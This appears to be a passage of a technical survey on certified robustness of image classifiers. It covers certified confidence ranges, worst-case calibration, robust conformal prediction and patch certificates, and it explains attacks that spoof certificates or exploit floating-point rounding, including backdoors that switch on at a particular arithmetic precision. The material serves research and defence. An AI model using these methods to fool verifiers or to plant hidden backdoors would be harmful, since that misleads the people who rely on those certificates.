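For the flat classifier, one level at 0.55 with a share of 1 gives a bound of 0.55 for every $r$. In practice, the program has to allow for error because it uses a finite sample. With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, it can only assume a share of about 99.4%. The average then provably stays above one half for changes of up to 0.58, compared with 0.055 for the simple bound with a similar allowance.

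These ranges are also useful after an attack. The program receives only the altered picture, but Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that a guarantee around that picture also covers the original, because distance is the same in both directions. If the attacker moved the picture by a distance of at most 0.25, a range computed for that distance contains the confidence the original would have had.

Kumar's group also compared certified radius with softmax score, using the smoothed CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues at $\sigma = 0.25$, and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had low scores and radii near the maximum of about 0.95 that sampling allows, and some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii. Qin and colleagues found that confidence rose with distance, but they averaged over large groups of images and used ordinary networks, which may explain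 the apparent conflict. For a single image and a network trained with noise, the score is evidently a poor guide to the radius.

### Worst-case calibration

A certified range for a model's confidence doesn't make that confidence accurate, and Kumar's group warn that the range could give users a false sense of security. Emde's group therefore combine the ranges for many test inputs into a bound on calibration under attack. They assume that label certificates cover the same input changes, so an attacker can't turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

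One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Let $l_n$ and $u_n$ be the ends of the certified range for input $n$, and let $c_n$ be its outcome. The gap is widest when every correct prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest, so the worst Brier score is

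$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(c_n - c_n\, l_n - (1 - c_n)\,u_n\big)^2$$

Suppose a network smoothed with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ classifies two inputs, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.25. The network gets the first right with a confidence of 0.90, which is guaranteed to stay between 0.78 and 0.96. It gets the second wrong with a confidence of 0.60, for which the guaranteed range is 0.40 to 0.77. Without an attack, the Brier score is (0.10² + 0.60²)/2, or 0.185. In the worst case, the first confidence falls to 0.78 and the second rises to 0.77, so the score is (0.22² + 0.77²)/2, or 0.32. In experiments at radius 0.25, the worst-case score was about double the ordinary one for networks smoothed with little noise, and less than 50% higher for those smoothed with more.

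The expected calibration error has no such formula, because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel when they fall in the same bucket. With buckets 0.1 wide, the confidences that maximise the Brier score, 0.78 and 0.77, share a bucket. The correct prediction's confidence is 0.22 too low and the wrong one's is 0.77 too high, so the calibration error is (0.77 − 0.22)/2 = 0.275. If the attacker leaves the correct prediction's confidence at 0.80, it falls in the next bucket, the two errors no longer cancel, and the calibration error is (0.20 + 0.77)/2 = 0.485.

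Finding the worst case therefore means choosing both a bucket and a confidence for every prediction. This is a mixed-integer program, and with 2,000 predictions and ten buckets it has 20,000 yes-or-no variables. Emde's group solve it approximately with an iterative method called ADMM. It found errors up to 20 points higher than gradient ascent did, but there is no proof that it found the highest error, so the result can be too low. The result can also be too high if no real attack can reach the ends of the certified ranges, so it isn't strictly a certificate.

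These are their worst-case estimates for CIFAR-10, from the best-calibrated of the networks with nearly the highest certified accuracy:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Training against calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Training against calibration attacks helps at the larger radii, but the error is still above 40%, which makes the confidence almost meaningless as a probability. On ImageNet the improvement was only 1–2%.

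*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for medical images that needs less computation and works on any trained network. For each confidence bucket, it calculates a bound by adding the calibration error measured on clean pictures, an allowance for sampling error, and the most that an attack could move the confidence. It estimates this last term from gradients at held-out validation pictures. As the circle example showed, a gradient at one point doesn't limit changes further away, so the bound may be a useful estimate but isn't proven. In tests with L2 changes of up to 0.1, it held in 90–99% of buckets, but on pictures from a different source it held in as few as 23% for one network.

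### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

Conformal prediction can build a set of classes that is guaranteed to contain the true class with 90% probability. It gives each class a score that is low when the class fits the picture well, such as 1 minus its softmax output. It computes the true class's score on each held-out picture and chooses a threshold so that at least 90% of these scores are at or below it. With 99 held-out pictures, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new picture, the set contains every class with a score at or below the threshold.

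An attack breaks this guarantee by raising the true class's score. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed this in 2022 and proposed a fix based on randomized smoothing. Their method, robust conformal prediction, keeps the 90% guarantee for every change up to a stated size.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) builds prediction sets from the classes whose scores are at or below a threshold, and raises that threshold to account for attacks. If a change of size $\varepsilon$ can raise a class's score by at most $L\varepsilon$, then raising the threshold by $L\varepsilon$ keeps the true class in the set if it was there before the attack. The scores use a sigmoid with temperature $T$, so with a 1-Lipschitz network the threshold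 rises by $\varepsilon/(4T)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $T = 0.1$, a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.65, and a class with a score of 0.62 joins the set.

On ImageNet, with a 90% guarantee and L2 changes of up to 0.02, their sets contained 111 classes on average and took 0.012 seconds to compute. A leading smoothing method, using a different network and 1,024 noisy copies per picture, took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 classes, which is always correct but uninformative. Even 111 classes is a lot for such a small change, equivalent to 5 grey levels in one colour channel of one pixel.

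Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy of each picture. They run ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy copies but aim for a stricter level than they promise. To guarantee coverage of $1 - \alpha$ under changes of up to $r$, the level is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a 90% guarantee requires a level of 96.3% for changes of up to 0.25, and 98.9% for changes of up to 0.5. In CIFAR-100 tests by Akhavan Attar and colleagues, without attacks or noise, the average set grew from 3.2 classes at a level of 90% to 6.9 at 95%, 13.3 at 97.5% and 25.8 at 99%. Going by those figures, protection against changes of up to 0.5 would make the sets about eight times larger, and somewhat more if the noise makes the pictures harder to classify.

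The 90% coverage is an average over the held-out pictures, the new pictures and, in the single-copy method, the noise. If a fifth of the pictures are taken at night, coverage could be 99% by day and 54% at night. The single-copy method also needs fresh noise that the attacker can't predict, since an attacker who knows the noise can break the guarantee.

Users who want to keep the ordinary small prediction sets can instead calculate how far coverage might fall under attack. Massena's group use an additional set of held-out images to compute a lower limit on coverage that holds for all attack sizes at once. They found that earlier limits, including the one from Gendler and colleagues, contained a mathematical error similar to overfitting.

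None of these guarantees limits the size of the set. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the sets as large as possible, which makes them less informative. The guarantees also cover only the stated kind of change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that showing a language model the answers of other models can make it change its own, which lowers coverage. It also reports that recalibrating for each model doesn't restore the coverage.

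### Four statements a user might receive

The table compares four numbers that a classifier could report with the label "stop sign":

| Statement | What it means | Where it holds | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score: 99% | "Stop sign" has a clear lead in the scores | At this picture only | 1 |
| Calibrated score: 90% | About 90% of predictions with this score are correct | On average, for pictures like those used for tuning | 1 |
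| Certified radius: 0.5 | No smaller L2 change alters the label | For every picture within 0.5 of this one | 1 with a Lipschitz network, up to 100,000 with smoothing |
| Certified confidence interval: 78–96% at 0.25 | No L2 change of up to 0.25 moves the confidence out of this range | For every picture within 0.25 of this one | As for the radius |

Only a calibrated confidence score indicates how often the label is right, and calibration is hard to verify even without an attacker. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about 10 million samples to bound the calibration error to within about 0.02.

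A certified interval is more useful when the same confidence is also calibrated on unaltered pictures. Suppose a car acts on a label only if the lower end of the interval is at least 95%. If the attacker's change was within the stated size, the original picture must have had the same label and a confidence of at least 95%. If the classifier is calibrated, at most about 5% of such originals are labeled wrongly. An attacker can still make the car ignore signs it would have read correctly. An attacker can also make the car act on some pictures it would otherwise have rejected, but only if their original confidence was at least 95%.

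## What a certified radius does not cover

Even if the proof and software are correct, a certified classifier can give wrong answers, some with large radii.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

A certificate applies equally to correct labels and to mistakes, such as the truck labelled "frog". Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true label when the classifier is used, which no current method comes close to providing.

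Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, object to the usual description of the radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description is accurate only if the current prediction is right. If an attacker has already altered the picture, the nearest class change may lead back to the correct class. A certificate for the altered panda picture that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" would bound the distance back to "panda" or to some third class.

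An extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the votes. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of 0.34 for every image. On CIFAR-10 this classifier would be right 10% of the time, so its certified accuracy at that radius would also be 10%. Someone with a labeled test set can detect the problem by measuring certified accuracy, but a user who receives only a single prediction and its radius can't.

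Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. That seems too strong when the size of the attacker's change has a known limit, since a radius above that limit proves that the classifier would give the original picture the same label. The label may still be wrong, but the classifier would have made the same mistake without the attack.

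### Far from the training data

People often expect a classifier to be unsure about inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks do the opposite. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The softmax confidence in some class then approaches 100%. The proof has four steps:

1. A ReLU network has finitely many polytopes, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. The ray of points $\alpha x$ therefore reaches a last polytope and stays there.
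2. Inside that polytope every score is linear plus a constant, so class $k$ has the score $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$.
3. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ leads every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

The result requires only that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ within a polytope, and ordinary training almost never produces identical weights. Suppose the two highest scores rise by 0.5 and 0.3 per unit of distance along the ray. After 50 units, the gap between them is about 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. Temperature scaling only delays this. At a temperature of 10, the confidence reaches the same level after 500 units.

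Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test how much of the effect remains, Hein's group multiplied random noise images by a constant until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the results to the valid pixel range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

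One remedy is to train the network to assign low confidence to noise, including noise that an attack has modified to raise the confidence. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10, the average confidence stayed at 76.4%.

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add an extra class that means "unfamiliar". Its score is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights, while the other scores are linear in the features. Far from the data, the squared terms outgrow the linear ones, so the extra class provably gets the highest score. They also note that layer normalization, which rescales the features inside a network,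 keeps the scores bounded and so prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

Like softmax confidence, distance to the decision boundary can be large far from any training data. Suppose all the training data lie within a distance of 2 from the origin, and the classes meet at the circle of radius 1. A perfect signed distance classifier outputs $f(x) = \|x\|_2 - 1$. At $\|x\|_2 = 100$ it outputs 99, which is the correct distance to the boundary. But the nearest training example is at least 98 away, so the training data provide no evidence about which class belongs there.

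The same happens in ReLU networks. Along almost every ray, the region of the predicted class eventually contains a widening cone around the ray, so the true distance to the decision boundary grows in proportion to $\alpha$. A tighter certificate would not help, because it would make the certified radius larger.

### Measuring the distance to the data instead

A natural remedy is to measure how far an input is from the training data. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* trains a network whose output approximates the signed distance to the edge of the region the data occupy. The output is positive inside the region and negative outside. In the circle example, the output for the input at distance 100 would be about −98, and the system could reject it.

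Training such a network requires examples from outside the data, which have to be generated because none exist. The method starts with random noise and trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate it from the real examples. It then moves the noise images towards the boundary the network has learned and repeats the process. The paper proves that the best possible 1-Lipschitz function for this task gives the signed distance up to a small constant, provided the artificial examples fill the space around the data and leave only a narrow gap.

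Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, an attack of L2 size $\varepsilon$ can change an example's output by at most $\varepsilon$. If a normal example scores 0.3 and an abnormal one −0.1, attacks smaller than 0.2 cannot reverse their order, even if both are attacked. Applying this to every pair gives a certified AUROC, a lower bound on the chance that a normal example outranks an abnormal one under attack.

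In the tests, the network learned one class at a time and had to reject the other nine:

| Data | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 38.4% | 22.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the method works for handwritten digits but barely works for small photographs. Two older methods without certificates reached 64.8% on CIFAR-10. A network trained on cats scored about 55% when it had to reject dogs. The paper attributes this to the L2 distance between pixels, which poorly measures whether two photographs show similar things. The approach is more reasonable for tables of measurements, where it ranked about seventh of 15 methods on average.

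### Everyday changes are large in pixel norms

A certificate in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.66 grey levels, as shown in the discussion of randomized smoothing. That is less than the smallest uniform change possible in a digital picture. Conversely, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole L2 change into a single value.

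Here are the L2 sizes of some other changes to a picture of this size:

| Change | L2 size |
|---|---|
| Brighten everything by 1 grey level | 1.5 |
| Brighten everything by 10 grey levels | 15 |
| Move one full-height edge between black and white by one pixel | 26 |
| Turn a black patch white, covering 2.4% of the pixels | 60 |

The largest certified radius in the ImageNet results for randomized smoothing was 3. Slightly brighter lighting or a camera movement that shifts the image by one pixel can easily change the image by more than this. The classifier may well give the changed image the same label, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

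A verifier can instead certify the transformation directly. Brightness has a single parameter $b$, the amount added to every value. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and score difference $g(x)$, brightening changes the score difference by $b$ times the sum of the weights, so the predicted class is safe for every $b$ smaller in size than

$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\left|\sum_i w_i\right|}$$

With $w = (3, -4)$ and $g(x) = 20$, the L-infinity distance is 20/7, or about 2.9, while the brightness certificate is 20. The L-infinity distance is smaller because it must account for changes that move the two values in opposite directions, which brightening never does. Like brightening, rotations and shifts have one or two parameters, but they affect the pixels in more complicated ways.

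Some changes to an image, such as rain or different facial features, can't be described by a simple parameter. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier methods, ApproxLine and GCERT, that instead certify movements through the internal space of an image generator. Its own method, for models that process both images and text, uses text prompts to define the change. These certificates cover rain only as the generator or prompt represents it, and nobody has proved that real rain affects the classifier in the same way.

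### Certificates against stickers

An attacker with a sticker can completely change a small area of a picture without changing the rest. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, certifies predictions against such attacks by covering parts of the picture with blank squares. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to German traffic signs.

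One defense against adversarial patches uses 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers a square patch of 2.4% of the picture, wherever the patch is. The network classifies the picture under each mask. If all the answers agree, the program outputs that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the dissenting answer stays the same throughout, the program outputs it. If no dissenting answer passes this test, the program outputs the majority answer.

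To certify a test picture, the program checks that the network gives the true label under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. The argument for why this is enough runs as follows:

1. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, some mask hides it completely. Under that mask the picture is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the answer is correct.
2. If all 36 answers agree, they agree with this one and are correct.
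3. A wrong dissenting answer can't pass the test, because adding the mask that hides the patch changes it to the true label.
4. If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is itself a dissenter. Its answer stays correct under every second mask, so the program outputs the correct label.

This method certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50. A traffic sign's class often depends on a small symbol in the middle, which a mask can hide. In a smaller network, masks over the centre raised the error rate to 50–59%, and the program certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

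Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy, which holds for any patch of the stated size, rose to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean pictures with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The defended network was 85.7% accurate against real patches, but those patches had been designed to fool the network without its defence, so a better attack might lower accuracy further.

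The certificate also holds only for one square patch. The stop sign attack of Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers, which the certificate doesn't cover unless they all fit under one mask. The check also requires the clean picture and its true label, so it measures performance on a test set and can't establish whether a particular sign on the road is safe.

*MRCert* (2026) certifies images that may already contain a patch. On ImageNet, it certified more of these images than an earlier method, by 8.2% and 3.5% for the two patch sizes tested. It also warns that if the network misclassifies the clean image, an attacker may be able to get a certificate for a wrong label.

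An easier goal is to detect patches without recovering the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests such defences against actual patch attacks and reports success rates above 80%.

### Spoofed certificates

If a user trusts predictions with large radii, an attacker can aim for a large radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with a method they call the Shadow Attack. It leaves the certified ball entirely and relies on changes that are large in the L2 norm but hard to notice, such as soft shadows. For each wrong class, the attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

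$$L(x+\delta) + \lambda_c\, C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\, D(\delta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the wrong class. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack averages this loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns nearly all of them to the wrong class. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. $C$ penalises a large average change in any colour channel, $TV$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and $D$ penalises treating red, green and blue differently. The $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms.

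The attack found a misclassified version of every picture on which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. These are the average certified radii:

| Data | Noise $\sigma$ | Natural pictures | Attack pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
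| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues claim that the attack images have larger average radii in general, but the last two rows contradict this. On ImageNet, they tried only ten target classes to save time, so a fuller search might find attack images with larger radii. On CIFAR-10, a rule that trusts predictions with large radii would clearly favour the attack images.

They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. In the smaller networks, an average of 33% of the attack images were certified with a wrong label, while only 28% of natural images were certified with the correct label.

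All of these certificates are valid. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so if the original picture has a correct label with a radius of 0.47 and the altered one has a wrong label with a radius of 0.65, the attacker must have moved the picture by at least 1.12. That is outside the radius certified for the original. The attack succeeds because a change of that size can still look harmless to a person.

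Published radii can also help an attacker search for small input changes that alter the predicted class, since the attacker can skip any change within the radius. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in an attack that reduced the median size of such changes by more than 10%. They recommend keeping certificates confidential.

### When the radius is too large

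A certified radius guarantees that the prediction stays the same within it, even where the correct label changes. If someone turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong, even if the change falls within its certified radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such inputs invariance adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

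One study tested a network proved to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, or 102 grey levels per pixel. A program made test images by finding the closest digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changing the original to look more like it, within the 0.4 limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered images.

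On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, roughly as the certificate guaranteed. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of them (60% in the paper's introduction). On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched the human labels on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing.

Robust training seems to make this worse. Among digits that were automatically altered with changes of size 0.4 and that people then labelled differently, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for changes of up to 0.3 gave it 16% of the time. These changes were larger than the second network was trained for, so its result isn't a failure of its defence. Even networks trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

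Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of radius avoids the problem as long as the norm disagrees with human judgement. In their two ImageNet examples, an L2 change of about 20 turns a picture of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple, and a hermit crab into a strawberry, while random noise of the same size is almost invisible. A classifier with a radius above 20 around the goldfinch picture would have to give the pineapple picture the same label, and one with a smaller radius might change its answer because of faint noise. A distance that always matched human judgement would solve this, but finding one is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier, because the nearest labelled example under that distance would always have the right label.

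For photographs, this is still a distant concern. Certified L2 radii on ImageNet are around 1 to 3, far below the size of the pineapple perturbation. The gap is narrower on CIFAR-10, where the usual L-infinity test size is 8/255 and the paper cites work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people. Some defences are already designed to withstand changes of 32/255.

MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so a network can rely on clues that have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

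## Errors in the software that computes certificates

The theorems behind certified radii are about real numbers, but computers round. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can't store odd numbers above $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), and adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$. A radius computed from a correct theorem can therefore be wrong for the network as it runs on a computer.

Consider a classifier with one input number, whose class depends on the sign of

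$$g(x) = (x + 2^{24}) - 2^{24} - 0.5$$

In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel, the boundary is at 0.5, and the input 1.5 has a radius of 1. A 32-bit computer rounds $x + 2^{24}$ to an even number before it subtracts:

| Input | Exact $g$ | Computed $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The input 0.75 is well inside the radius of 1, yet the computer assigns it to the other class. A certifier that used the computed output would also report a radius of 1.5 instead of 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) separates errors in running the network from errors in calculating the certificate. Fixing one kind does not fix the other.

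### Lipschitz constants that come out too small

A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by $L$, so it is valid only if the program's $L$ is at least as large as the true constant. Many programs compute $L$ from each layer's spectral norm, which they estimate by power iteration. For a weight matrix $M$, they start with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly multiply it by $M^\top M$, which turns $v$ towards the direction that $M$ stretches most. The estimate is $\|Mv\|_2 / \|v\|_2$, the factor by which $M$ stretches the current $v$. $M$ stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Stopping early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large.

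Gram iteration approaches from above. It replaces the matrix with $M^\top M$, then does the same to the result, and so on. Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after $n$ steps

$$\|M\|_2 \;\le\; \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}$$

Suppose $M$ doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone, so its spectral norm is 2. All other layers have a constant of 1, the margin is 2.83, and the correct certificate is 1. Starting power iteration from (0.1, 1) gives:

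| Steps | $L$, power iteration | Radius | $L$, Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.97 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 2.03 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.13 | 2.001 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 2.000002 | 0.999999 |

The theorem doesn't support any of the radii computed by power iteration. If the iteration started at (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1 and the program would report a radius of 2.

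### Three faults in the GloRo code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in the reference code for GloRo, the training method with an extra "abstain" class. The most damaging was in how the code rescaled vectors during power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, it divided each vector by its length plus $10^{-9}$. For a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$, multiplication shrinks a vector of length 1 to length $10^{-10}$, and the rescaling brings it back to only 0.09. The vector keeps shrinking with each iteration, and the final estimate of the layer's Lipschitz constant is about 6% too low.

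To exploit this, they trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This barely affected the true Lipschitz constant but made the code's estimate far too small. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the correct figure is at most 13.2%.

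Another fault was that the code skipped every class whose score equalled the top score when comparing the top class with its rivals. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained and the code certified the prediction at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. The third fault was that rounding made the code calculate a Lipschitz constant of 0 for weights of around $10^{-38}$, which also led it to certify every prediction at any radius.

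The errors made little difference for networks trained in good faith. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier, with a machine-checked proof of its code, and it certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.3 percentage points.

### Rounding errors an attacker can find

A complete verifier certifies inputs right up to the true limit, which leaves no margin for rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this in MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove it robust, used the verifier to find the worst permitted change, and added tiny random changes until the real network misclassified the picture. They tried 32 pictures from each of two datasets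 on five implementations of the same convolution, and refuted the proof in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest implementation, which also introduces the most rounding error, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, computes bounds too loose to prove any of the darkened MNIST pictures robust, so it issued no false certificates for them. It did wrongly certify a network that Jia and Rinard had built to cause such an error. Verifiers like CROWN merge layers whose units are always on, and computing with the merged weights produces different rounding errors from running the original layers.

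Even for a linear classifier, whose boundary distance has an exact formula, rounding can make the computed distance too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) found adversarial examples just inside the computed radius for more than half of the random linear classifiers it tested, and for up to 15% of inputs to an MNIST neural network. These rates are based on the rounded size of each change to the input. They are lower, but still above zero, when the true size must lie within the radius. Some of the changes are smaller than the certified radius only in the 13th decimal place, a difference that would rarely matter. But the error grows with the number of inputs and operations, so subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a safe fix.

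Randomized smoothing can fail by much more. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, use a base classifier that checks whether

$$(x - a) + a = x$$

In exact arithmetic this always holds. On a computer it holds for almost every noisy copy of $a$, because each copy came from adding something to $a$, but it often fails for noisy copies of other numbers. With $a = 210/255$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, nearly all the noisy copies of $a$ pass, and smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26. The input 0 is inside that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies pass, so the majority vote gives the other class.

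The proof for smoothing depends on heavy overlap between the sets of noisy copies of two nearby pictures. In rounded arithmetic, the two sets may share almost no points, and the base classifier can tell them apart by their last digits. Voráček and Hein extended the method of exploiting this difference to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test pictures, yet every picture had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could add a component that exploits this difference to an ordinary classifier and get false certificates on a leaked test set.

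### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Verifying a network in exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the deployed network is robust if the deployed network rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) planted backdoors triggered by how the computer does arithmetic rather than by the input. The sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, so a neuron that computes it can switch the backdoor on at one precision and off at the other. One MNIST network with this neuron was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit.

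The order of addition can also be a trigger. Another of their networks, running on a GPU in PyTorch, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten pictures at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. Parallel hardware may change the order from run to run.

Interval bounds can fail to contain the result of adding the same numbers in a different order. For example, in single precision, adding 512 ones, then $2^{24}$, then $-2^{24}$ gives 512 without any rounding, so a verifier that follows this order gets an interval containing only 512. Adding $2^{24}$ first, then the ones, then $-2^{24}$ gives 0, because rounding removes each 1 as it is added.

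Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations. All ten caught the backdoor that depended on batch size but missed the precision backdoor and the backdoor based on the 512 ones. None of the deployment environments they tried triggered the 512-ones backdoor. They also reran a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that targets numerical errors in the verifier's optimization software. It fooled three of the eight configurations that could run it, while those based purely on bound propagation caught it.

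### How much this affects ordinary networks

Murray tested whether such errors matter in practice for the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. Murray found false certificates for all three of the certifier's networks (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10), but at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a gradient attack found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

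The result changed when Murray acted as an attacker who supplies the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The added number works like the $2^{24}$ in the opening example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates at radius 0.3. With similar changes to the other networks, it refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued).

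The large failures found so far involve networks that someone built or altered to make the certifier issue false certificates. Rounding is a small risk at the usual radii for a company that trains its own network, but a larger one for a company that downloads a network and trusts its certificates.

### Remedies and their costs

Outward rounding keeps interval bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Murray found that it eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but the rounding margins accumulate in 32-bit arithmetic. GPUPoly, a verifier that uses outward rounding, had a 32-bit certified accuracy of at most 0.02% on four of five image networks, compared with 41% to 74% in 64-bit arithmetic on the same networks. Outward rounding must also match the order of operations used in deployment, as the sum of 512 ones shows.

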